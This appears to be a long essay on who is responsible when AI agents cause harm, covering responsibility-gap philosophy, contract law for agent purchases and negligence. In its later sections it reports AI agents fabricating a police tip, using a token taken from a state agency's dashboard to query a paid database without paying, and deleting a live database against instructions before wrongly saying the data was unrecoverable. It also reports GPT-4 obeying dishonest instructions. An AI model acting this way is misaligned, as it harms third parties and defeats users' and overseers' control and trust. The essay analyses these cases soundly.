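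To support the second premise, Matthias imagined an elevator that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which loses the company a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A system that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so its makers can't remove them all beforehand. Matthias added that software agents often work out of their creators' sight, and the creators may not hear about a fault until much later.

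This fits Rosa's agent less well than it fits the elevator. The language model behind an agent usually stays the same between updates, so its maker can test it on thousands of shared folders before release, though it can't foresee every file name the agent will have to handle. Suppose the tests show that one tidying job in 5,000 destroys another person's only copy of something, and users run two million such jobs a month. The maker can then expect about 400 such losses a month, even though it can't predict that Daniel's recordings will be among them.

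Matthias considered statistical knowledge of this kind and dismissed it because it doesn't guarantee against errors. That seems too quick. We would blame a builder who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street, even though the builder can't say which passer-by they will hit. Matthias also conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without properly advertising their dangers, but called this a different point. It may be the most important point for the maker of Rosa's agent.

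### Blame for taking the risk

The third premise is true if it means that nobody controlled this particular deletion. The conclusion follows only if blame requires that kind of control. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can't steer or predict, without trying to find out what might go wrong. The vehicle injures bystanders. She had no control over it at the time, but she is plainly to blame because she could have taken more care before she let it go.

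Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can't arise from negligence, recklessness or malice. Hardly anyone would agree that a machine's independence excuses careless people, so those who believe in gaps need to explain what sort of conduct it does excuse. Königs doesn't rule out that such conduct exists, but thinks nobody has specified it clearly.

In the folder case, most of the obvious possibilities involve carelessness. The maker may have skipped the tests, or seen the failures and released the agent anyway without a warning. If the maker gave a clear warning and Rosa ignored it, she was careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which applies Matthias's argument to current agents, stresses that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of an agent, which makes it hard to blame one individual. They do lack complete control, but people can be blamed without it. We expect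 drivers to slow down on icy roads, for example, though they don't control the ice. The difficulty of picking out one individual is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, which existed before agents, though *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that it gets worse when agents set off one another's actions. For example, Daniel's own agent might have moved his recordings into the folder that morning because another member's agent had asked for them.

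### Blame for being in charge

People can also be responsible because of their position. Sven Nyholm, as summarised in Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), compares a person and a machine to a supervisor and a subordinate. We hold people responsible for what others do under their direction, even when they don't control the immediate causes. Himmelreich (2019) similarly argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

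Rosa commands her agent in the sense that she set the task and could have forbidden deletions. But a commander can usually question subordinates and learn which of them to trust, whereas Rosa got her agent ready-made, and its maker may change it overnight. Her position makes her partly responsible, mainly for the order she gave and for failing to restrict it.

Suppose Rosa had asked her cousin, rather than an agent, to tidy the folder, and the cousin had deleted the recordings despite a note reading "Daniel's takes, please keep". We would blame the cousin a good deal, and perhaps Rosa a little for giving vague instructions. If the agent ignores the same note, we would blame Rosa about as much, but we can't blame the agent as we would have blamed the cousin. This is the most persuasive kind of responsibility gap. Himmelreich defines a gap partly by this comparison, as a case in which nobody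 is responsible but a human who had done the same thing would have been. Königs objects that the comparison is vague, since a human might have done the same thing blamelessly. But it is hard to imagine how the cousin could have been blameless with the note in plain view.

The cousin's share will often fall to the maker, whose tests should have shown that the agent overlooks such notes. If the maker tested thoroughly, warned users and fixed the problems it found, and the agent still failed in some new way, the cousin's share falls to nobody. This can happen, but it takes more care from everybody than the word "autonomous" suggests.

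### Answering without being at fault

Daniel will want somebody to talk to him even if nobody was careless. Kiener (2022) asked whether people could bridge a responsibility gap by choosing to take responsibility. It would be valuable for a maker to announce that it will answer for wrongful deletions, but the makers Daniel most needs to hear from may be the least likely to do so.

Kiener's later *AI and Responsibility* argues that answering is an obligation. Kiener borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to shrug and call it bad luck. Kiener argues that the driver owes the parents an answer because he caused the death and, like every driver, had an obligation to guard against such accidents. Those two conditions are enough, even if the driver did everything he should have.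 He can answer briefly by saying what happened, that he took care, and that he is sorry.

Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason for doing something remains even when we fail to do it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today as planned has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, someone who had reason to protect other people's files and ended up destroying them still has reason to do the next best thing.

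Rosa meets both conditions, since her instruction led to the deletion and anyone who tidies a shared folder should guard against destroying other people's work. She owes Daniel an apology and an account of what she asked for. She doesn't have to explain how the model works, because Kiener separates answering for a harm from explaining it technically. The engineers, the testers and the designers of the agent's interface may owe him answers as well, though apologies from everyone might still not bring back his recordings. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few, and that the difficulty lies in dealing with them all.

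Many philosophers would say that the lorry driver isn't answerable, because the death doesn't reflect any judgement of his that he could defend or revise. Kiener admits that the argument is not conclusive. It describes well what decent people do after an accident, but it establishes something closer to accountability than to blame. Matthias could therefore accept all of it and still say that nobody is to blame.

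### Would a gap matter?

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, opposes both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. As Danaher summarises the reasoning, if we can trace the harm to a human, that person is responsible, and if we can't, it is a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly hold that a machine's harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is control, since makers ought to build machines whose risks are morally acceptable.

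Harm that is nobody's fault is not new. Matthias's first example is a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. If Daniel's loss is like that, it is bad luck.

Daniel may still resent it. Oimann and Tollon suggest in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the dispute depends on an older question, how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to attitudes such as resentment. If resentment needs a fitting target, Daniel should let his go once he learns that everybody took care. But he may never learn this, because the maker holds the record of what the agent did and the results of its own tests. Without them, he can hardly tell whether the maker was careful.

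That complicates Königs's answer to the worry that gaps would encourage carelessness. He points out that careless people would still face blame, demands for compensation and punishment, because gaps excuse only those who took care. This is right in principle, but it works only if somebody can tell who was careful and who was not.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that worries nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The disagreement is partly over the definition of "gap". Königs defines a gap as the absence of a responsible person because of a machine's autonomy. He adds in a footnote that if the definition also required that somebody ought to be responsible, his claim would be that there are no gaps.

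Danaher goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome a gap, because some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients may reason correctly and still feel guilty about the other. People deal with such choices by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, by making it and living with the consequences, or by handing it to someone else. Handing it to another person only moves the burden to them, but a machine has no conscience. Letting a machine decide might therefore spare everyone some pain, if we accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result.

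Tidying the folder wasn't a tragic choice, because nobody had to lose anything. Asking the choir would have saved the recordings. Danaher, who claims only that some responsibility gaps are good, would have no reason to welcome this one. It would be different if the folder were full, nobody could pay for more space, and either Daniel's recordings or another member's had to go. Rosa might be glad to leave that choice to an agent, but only if the two owners agreed beforehand, since one of them, not Rosa, would lose recordings.

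### Tracking and tracing

Engineers could design systems so that somebody is always responsible for what they do, rather than look for somebody to blame afterwards. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew on value sensitive design and wrote mainly about weapons, but meant their account to apply more widely. They thought that having a human "in the loop" was not enough, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on has little control. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

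The **tracking** condition says that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. For example, a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies did very well, but it failed this condition because it was looking for snow. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

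Rosa's agent failed in much the same way. It should delete a redundant draft of Rosa's and keep Daniel's only recording, but it relied on the file names, which would have looked the same in both cases. A maker can test for this by giving an agent two folders that are identical except for who owns the files, and checking whether it acts differently.

The condition leaves open whose reasons count. They might be the user's, the designers' or those of the legislators who made the rules. Daniel had no part in designing or using the agent, so his interests count only if one of those people takes them into account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. If Rosa had sent the agent to destroy Daniel's recordings out of spite, it would have tracked her reasons perfectly, and she would clearly be to blame.

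The **tracing** condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is modeled on the drunk driver, who can't drive safely at the time of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Operators should likewise check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check reasonably easy. Rosa, for example, ought to find out whether her agent can delete other people's files, and its maker ought to make sure she can find out without reading a manual.

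They also describe how a gap can open even though somebody understands the machine well. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume the commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders know they are responsible but overestimate the weapon. So neither group understands both the weapon's limits and its own responsibility. In the folder case, the engineers know the agent is bad at judging who owns a file, and expect users to check. Rosa knows she will have to answer to the choir, but assumes any modern agent can tell who owns each file.

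Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this is arguably a responsibility gap. By Königs's test there isn't one, at least in Rosa's case, because engineers who knew about the weakness and left it to people who didn't know were careless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is more useful as advice to designers, who can close the gap. The maker could tell users about the weakness in one plain sentence, or prevent the agent from deleting anything its user didn't create. Changing the surroundings can also work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists their own lane, and the choir could use a folder that lets members delete only their own files.

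### The moral crumple zone

When nobody fully controlled what caused a harm, people sometimes still blame whoever was closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with their press coverage, and describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that in a complex automated system the human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". This can happen by accident or by design.

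Users who click "approve" can easily be blamed for outcomes that others mostly controlled. Suppose Rosa's agent had asked, "Clean up choir folder (43 items)?", and she had agreed. The log would show her approval, and Daniel would reasonably conclude that she had deleted his work. But most of the control lay with whoever decided what the agent would count as clutter and what the prompt would leave out.

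Rosa doesn't fit the idea perfectly, though. She chose to use the agent, benefited from it, and could have said no or asked for the list of files. An employee whose company tells them to approve an agent's work all day fits better, because refusing may cost them their job. And if the prompt had read "Delete 43 files, including 12 that Daniel uploaded?", blaming Rosa would not be a mistake.

One way to judge a confirmation prompt is to ask whether harmful actions would become much more common without it. If they would, the prompt gives users some control, and it is fair to expect them to use it. If the number would hardly change, as the low refusal rate among Anthropic's testers suggests for some prompts, the prompt mainly makes the user look responsible for the harm.

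Elish's evidence comes from a few prominent accidents, so it shows that this happens but not how often. Observers don't always make this mistake. Some of the students Friedman and Millett interviewed excused people who had deferred to an authority, though the students had longer to think than most people spend on a news report.

### Getting an agent to cheat

If blame requires knowledge, people who want to avoid blame have a reason not to know too much. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people use software to avoid knowing. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

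In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. People using the machine either wrote a rule for each possible roll, picked example data for the machine to learn from, or set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people went through the same procedure but could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were nearly identical.

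| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported them themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

The last figure is a little harsher than it looks, because the researchers counted only the "accuracy" end of the seven-position dial as honest. A person who moved it by one notch counted as a partial cheat, though a large minority turned it all the way to profit. The stakes were also tiny, and people may behave differently when cheating would hurt somebody they can picture. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that people who write "if I roll a 1, report a 6" have to admit to themselves what they are doing, while turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the details to the machine.

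People usually instruct current agents in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions were less alarming. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine, they said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the machine than from the human.

The bigger difference was in how often the helpers obeyed. In a summary with the same title, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that human helpers carried out fully dishonest instructions 42% of the time, even though they earned a bonus for obeying, while GPT-4 did so 93% of the time. In a second game, about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating made the models obey less often, but general appeals to ethics had much less effect. GPT-4 is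 now an old model, and current ones may refuse more often.

The experiments measured what people asked for and what their helpers did, not whom anyone blamed afterwards, but they do bear on Matthias's first premise. A person who turns the dial to "maximize profit" doesn't know which numbers the machine will report, but that ignorance is hardly an excuse when it was part of the attraction. When a human helper goes along with a dishonest request, the helper shares the blame, and when one refuses, the cheating stops there. Whether software refuses such a request depends on its maker.

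Rosa's instruction to remove old drafts and duplicates was vague but innocent. If she had suspected that some of the files belonged to other people, and for that reason had told the agent to free as much space as it could and not to bother her with the details, Daniel could blame her for not knowing whose they were.

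## Is a person bound by a deal an agent made?

Even when nobody is to blame for a bad purchase, somebody has to pay for it. Kasbah's users could back out of their agents' deals because Chavez had told them the deals weren't binding. Most shops don't offer that option. Suppose Mike, the student in Chavez's thesis who wanted Mahler's Fourth Symphony, tells a present-day agent to buy one copy on CD for at most $12. The agent confuses the price with the quantity and orders twelve copies at $11 each from an online shop, which expects $132.

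### If Mike had sent a friend

Agency law binds a principal to a deal if the agent had authority to make it. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever else the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. The second part is called implied authority, and the law needs it because nobody spells out everything. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post office $75. The employer set a tight deadline and no price limit, so the choice was probably reasonable and the employer has to pay. If the employer had set a $100 limit, the assistant might have to pay the extra $50 (Riedl and Desai, 2025, *AI Agents and the Law*).

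Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may make the deal. If Mike had told the shop that a friend would be choosing some CDs for him, the shop could hold him to all twelve, whatever he had told the friend in private. Mike could then recover the cost of the eleven extra copies, $121, from the friend. If Mike had given the shop no such impression, he would owe nothing unless he accepted the deal afterwards, for example by keeping the CDs, and the shop could pursue the friend instead.

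A software agent can't take the friend's place. In American law, agency is a relationship to which both sides consent, and a program can't consent. It also has no money to pay the $121 and doesn't fear a lawsuit. Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, therefore think it is a mistake to equate software agents with human ones.

They still use agency law as a guide to the problems that designers need to solve. Human and software agents both receive instructions that can't cover every case. A human agent also owes the principal loyalty, which computer scientists' standard theory of agents leaves out, and shadow principals make that omission serious. Desai and Riedl also explain that the law lets agents bind their principals because nobody could rely on an agent's word if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones. This is a good argument for holding Mike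 to the order, and it doesn't depend on the agent being human.

### Electronic agents in American law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state has adopted it except New York, which has its own law. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual". Two such agents can make a contract even if no person knew about it. According to the Act's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and the intention a contract requires comes from how people program and use it. The order for twelve CDs is therefore Mike's, much as if he had sent it by email.

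The drafters foresaw that programs might learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts free to take account of that. Proskauer points out that the comments assume an agent's programmers and users want roughly the same thing, whereas a maker might program an agent to favour a particular shop.

E-SIGN, the federal law on electronic contracts, also prevents anyone from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when that is so.

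UETA lets people undo some errors. Suppose Mike orders CDs from the shop's website himself and types 12 instead of 1, and the site takes the order without a confirmation screen. He can cancel if he tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the CDs and hasn't benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms of sale.

But in our example Mike typed nothing wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that people may also be able to cancel purchases made by their shopping agents if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. The official comments support a narrower reading, in which the right covers only a person's own errors while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. That reading is hard to defend as fair, because it protects Mike better against his own typing errors than against his agent's misreading,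 even though he had more control over the typing. The drafters were probably picturing a customer who deals with a company's machine without an agent of their own.

Mike could also cancel if he and the shop had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as sending back every order for more than ten items for confirmation, and the shop had skipped it. Few shoppers have such an agreement. Otherwise he must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps him most if the shop knew or had reason to know that something was wrong. Twelve copies of one symphony is an unusual order, but a teacher might place it, so Mike would probably have to pay or hope that the shop accepts returns.

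### What can an automated seller know?

The law of mistake is harder to apply when nobody at the shop looked at the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this difficulty in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it failed to update part of its system, which then stopped receiving prices from other markets, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's software then treated some customers who had borrowed to trade as short of funds, and bought ether for them at the best price it could find, about 10 bitcoin each, or roughly 250 times the market rate. The offer came from a program belonging to a trading firm, B2C2, whose programmer had included that price as a fallback in case the program couldn't get enough data from the exchange.

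Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had believed they would pay something close to the market price, and B2C2 must have known that. The court rejected this argument by four to one. Both programs had done what their instructions required, so the majority examined what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They accepted that he had not set the price to exploit a mistake. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought any such trader would have seen at once that there had been a serious mistake.

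The two approaches could lead to different results for a shop. The programmer who built the checkout presumably let customers order as many CDs as the shop had in stock and gave no thought to confused agents. An order for 1,200 copies might therefore stand under the majority's reasoning, but the shop couldn't enforce it under Mance's, because anyone who saw 1,200 Mahler CDs going to a student's flat would suspect an error. An order for twelve would probably stand under either approach.

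The majority's approach gives traders certainty, but it rewards a company for having nobody look at its orders. Mance's approach is fairer to Mike. The majority were dealing with programs that always respond the same way to the same input, so their reasoning doesn't settle what a seller using a language model should be treated as knowing.

### The UN's model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts trade laws for countries to adopt, completed its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The law has force only in countries that enact it. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

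UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the Model Law lists factors that help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. Mike started the agent, set the limit and gets the CDs, while the maker only runs the computers, so the order is attributed to Mike. But attribution means only that the order is treated as a person's action rather than the machine's. Other law determines whether Mike has to pay for it. The Model Law also does not affect any claim he may have against the maker.

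Article 8 deals with unexpected actions. It is optional, because some of the countries involved thought existing law was enough. It prevents the shop from relying on the order if both of these conditions hold:

- **Mike's expectations:** he could not reasonably have expected the action.
- **The shop's knowledge:** the shop knew, or ought to have known, that he didn't expect it.

Mike probably meets the first condition. The drafters meant it to cover actions that, if known from the start, would have led a person to refuse the contract or accept it only on fundamentally different terms. His case would be weaker if the maker had clearly warned him that the agent sometimes mistakes prices for quantities. He fails the second condition because the shop saw only an ordinary-looking order for twelve CDs. An order for 1,200 would probably meet both conditions.

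UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user started it. The rule was close to the Singapore majority's approach, but UNCITRAL decided to leave the matter to judges. Article 8 is closer to Mance's view because it covers what the shop ought to have known as well as what it knew.

Article 8 applies "unless otherwise agreed", so the shop could avoid it. Companies that trade with each other through software can sensibly make their own arrangements for errors. But a shop could add a sentence to its terms of sale making customers pay for whatever their agents order, and most customers would never read it. Unless consumer law overrides such terms, Article 8 would give people like Mike very little protection.

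### Extra protection for consumers

The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers and legal scholars, adopted 25 model rules for consumers' "digital assistants" in April 2025. The rules also treat the assistant as a tool. According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. Buying twelve CDs instead of one seems a clear example, so Mike probably wouldn't have to pay.

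This limit appears to depend on how the assistant behaved, not on what the shop knew. If so, the shop could lose the sale even though it did nothing wrong. At the webinar, law professor Sophia Tang raised the concern that such rules might be unfair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. The shop can easily absorb the loss on a few CDs, but the objection is more serious if it has engraved Mike's name on twelve cases, or if the seller is another student with one box of records.

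The institute's rules also put duties on whoever supplies the assistant. Under Article 6, the supplier has to let the consumer either confirm a purchase or object to it, or opt out altogether. If Mike's agent had asked "Order 12 copies for $132?" and he had approved without reading, he would find it much harder to argue that the order was unexpected, though the approval would be weak evidence that he wanted twelve. Other articles cover conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about problematic sellers they know of. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, cautioned that some of the rules could be rigid enough to hold back innovation.

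The rules are only a proposal, and *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) argues that existing EU law provides little guidance. Busch helped write the institute's rules and unsurprisingly recommends them as a model, but the gaps he describes are real. EU law requires a consumer who orders online to acknowledge explicitly that the order means paying, usually by pressing a button that says so. An agent that operates a browser can press the button, but one that sends its order directly to the shop's system never encounters it. Busch finds it unclear whether an agent can acknowledge this for its user. If it can't, Mike might be able to refuse even the one CD he wanted, and shops would have little reason to deal with agents.

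European shoppers can undo many bad purchases more simply, because they can usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. This includes CDs if the wrapping is intact. The right doesn't cover plane tickets, so it wouldn't have helped Rosa with her €120 flight.

### Signed instructions

A shop often has trouble checking a human agent's authority because it can't hear what the principal said in private. Desai and Riedl note that software could be required to show the other side the limits of its authority. Engineers have begun to build this into payments with Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which was announced in 2025 and reached version 0.2 in 2026. AP2 uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital records, so anyone can check who approved them and whether they have been altered since.

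AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses a Checkout Mandate to cover what the agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate to cover the payment. According to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), an unofficial guide, the Checkout Mandate has two stages. An open mandate records the user's goals and limits before the agent has chosen anything, and a closed mandate then authorises one particular purchase.

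Mike might sign an open mandate for "one CD of Mahler's Fourth, $12 in total". If the agent then presents an order for twelve CDs at $132, a program can compare the two and reject the order because both the quantity and the total are too high, without a language model having to interpret anything. If the shop receives the limit but ignores it, Mike has good evidence that the shop should have known about the error. The table shows how this could change the outcome for the twelve CDs.

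| Rules | The shop sees only the order | The shop also sees Mike's limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency law, if a friend had ordered | Mike pays if he had led the shop to trust the friend | Mike doesn't have to pay |
| UETA and the law of mistake | Mike probably pays | Mike can probably cancel |
| Model Law without Article 8 | The order is Mike's, and other law decides whether he pays | The same |
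| Model Law with Article 8 | Mike pays | The shop can't rely on the order |
| European Law Institute's rules | Mike probably doesn't have to pay | Mike doesn't have to pay |

The details of the mandate matter. If Mike had signed only "no more than $12 per order", the agent could have placed twelve $11 orders without exceeding the limit.

The signature can also count against the user. AP2 describes the mandate as "non-repudiable" proof of intent, meaning that the user can't plausibly deny having given it. Strictly, though, the mandate proves only that Mike signed a particular text. If the agent drafts it from his spoken request and writes "twelve" where he said "one", he may sign it with as little attention as people give other prompts. The shop would then have strong evidence that he agreed to something he never wanted. A mandate is fairest to users when they set the limits themselves, in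 a few plain words, and can see what they are signing.

### Disputing the payment

People who regret a card purchase often ask their bank to reverse the payment. Visa's rules of October 2026 added duties for companies that run shopping agents but no separate dispute process, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) by Chargeflow, which sells services to merchants who contest disputes. The ordinary rules for purchases made without a physical card apply, and the merchant bears the loss unless it wins the dispute or a secure form of payment shifts the cost of fraud to the cardholder's bank.

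Mike's purchase wasn't fraud, though. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* reports that the rules Visa introduced in April 2026 hold cardholders responsible for their agents' purchases as if they were their own. Someone who orders twelve CDs and receives twelve CDs has little to dispute, so Mike would probably have to ask the shop to take them back. Even a successful dispute would only return his money without cancelling the contract, so the shop could still sue him for the price.

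Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a safeguard that works earlier, with the network checking each agent's purchase against limits the user has set. A $12 limit would have stopped the $132 payment. American Express goes further by promising to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. This seems fairer to users than Visa's rule, because American Express can see how often each agent makes mistakes and refuse to register the bad ones, while Mike may not learn that his agent is unreliable until the CDs arrive.

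Limits and signatures protect the buyer less when a purchase satisfies every instruction and is still useless. TinyFish gives the example of a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller, with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and check in their bags again. The mandate would show that the agent obeyed, and the airline sold exactly the ticket the agent ordered. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* notes that the dispute system doesn't yet collect evidence of why an agent chose one option over another. Without that evidence, a traveller like Rosa would find it hard to show a bank, or the agent's maker, that the agent had chosen badly.

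## Who pays when an agent causes harm?

If the shop accepts returns, Mike can fix his agent's mistake with little more than a trip to the post office. Other mistakes cause losses that nobody can reverse, and the person harmed may never have used an agent.

### A false tip and a deleted database

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near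 the street named on the page, but the page did not describe anyone.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police hadn't known about it because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

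Anthropic was both the maker and the user, so it clearly had to answer for the incident. It met the police and described what happened in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and began changing how it trains its models. The police probably lost little beyond staff time to the tip, so they could ask for little more than an explanation and a change of practice.

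In another case from the same report, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. If an ordinary customer's agent did this, the customer might never learn that a fee was due.

Anthropic found these cases by searching its own records. It reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which neither a user nor a victim could have done.

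In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that its user, Jason Lemkin, was building, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and got it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and said Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

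Lemkin's instruction was about as clear as it could be, but there was no barrier between the agent and the live data, and Replit was much better placed than he was to build one. He could have kept his own backup, though, and a court would probably have asked why he hadn't if the data had been lost for good.

### Who was careless?

Someone who suffers a loss can bring a negligence claim against whoever carelessly caused it, whether that is the agent's user, deployer or maker. A user might give an agent access to files it didn't need, a deployer might let it issue refunds with no upper limit, and a maker might release it without testing what it deletes.

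In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a way to decide how much care is enough. A person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss, they are careless when

B < P × L

Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, but it helps to explain why Rosa and her agent's maker can be in different positions. Suppose Daniel, the pianist whose recordings Rosa's agent deleted, would have to spend €900 on a studio to record them again. Suppose also that the agent destroys another person's only copy in one tidying job out of 5,000, as in the earlier example. The expected loss is then 18 cents a job. If checking the list of files takes Rosa two minutes and her time is worth €15 an hour,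 checking costs 50 cents, which is more than the expected loss, so by Hand's test she needn't check.

But an agent can destroy other people's files only in folders that contain them. If a tenth of the jobs involve shared folders, the risk in those jobs is one in 500 and the expected loss is €1.80. Rosa knew that the choir shared the folder, so she should have looked at the list. But she didn't know the failure rate. If the maker's advertising had led her to believe that the agent made such mistakes once in 50,000 shared folders, she would have put the expected loss at about 2 cents, and a court might well excuse her.

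The maker knows the rate, or could find it out. With two million jobs a month, it can expect 400 losses costing €360,000 in total. Suppose a rule that stops the agent from deleting files its user didn't create would prevent nine in ten of these losses, and would cost €50,000 a month in engineering work and customer complaints. The rule would prevent €324,000 of harm a month, so it would be careless to leave it out.

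Negligence also requires that the harm was foreseeable. A company that makes coding agents can no longer claim that it couldn't have foreseen one deleting a live database. Anthropic's reports likewise make it harder for Anthropic to claim this if a model submits another false form. That gives less candid companies a reason not to report such incidents, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

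The main difficulty for a victim is proof, since the maker holds the test results.

### When the deployer answers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it, and Air Canada refused to pay.

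In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline responsible for an inaccurate answer from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He also rejected the idea that Moffatt should have checked the answer against the linked page, since customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

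The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. But its reasoning about checking matters for agents, because a company that offers customers an automated helper can't easily blame them for believing it.

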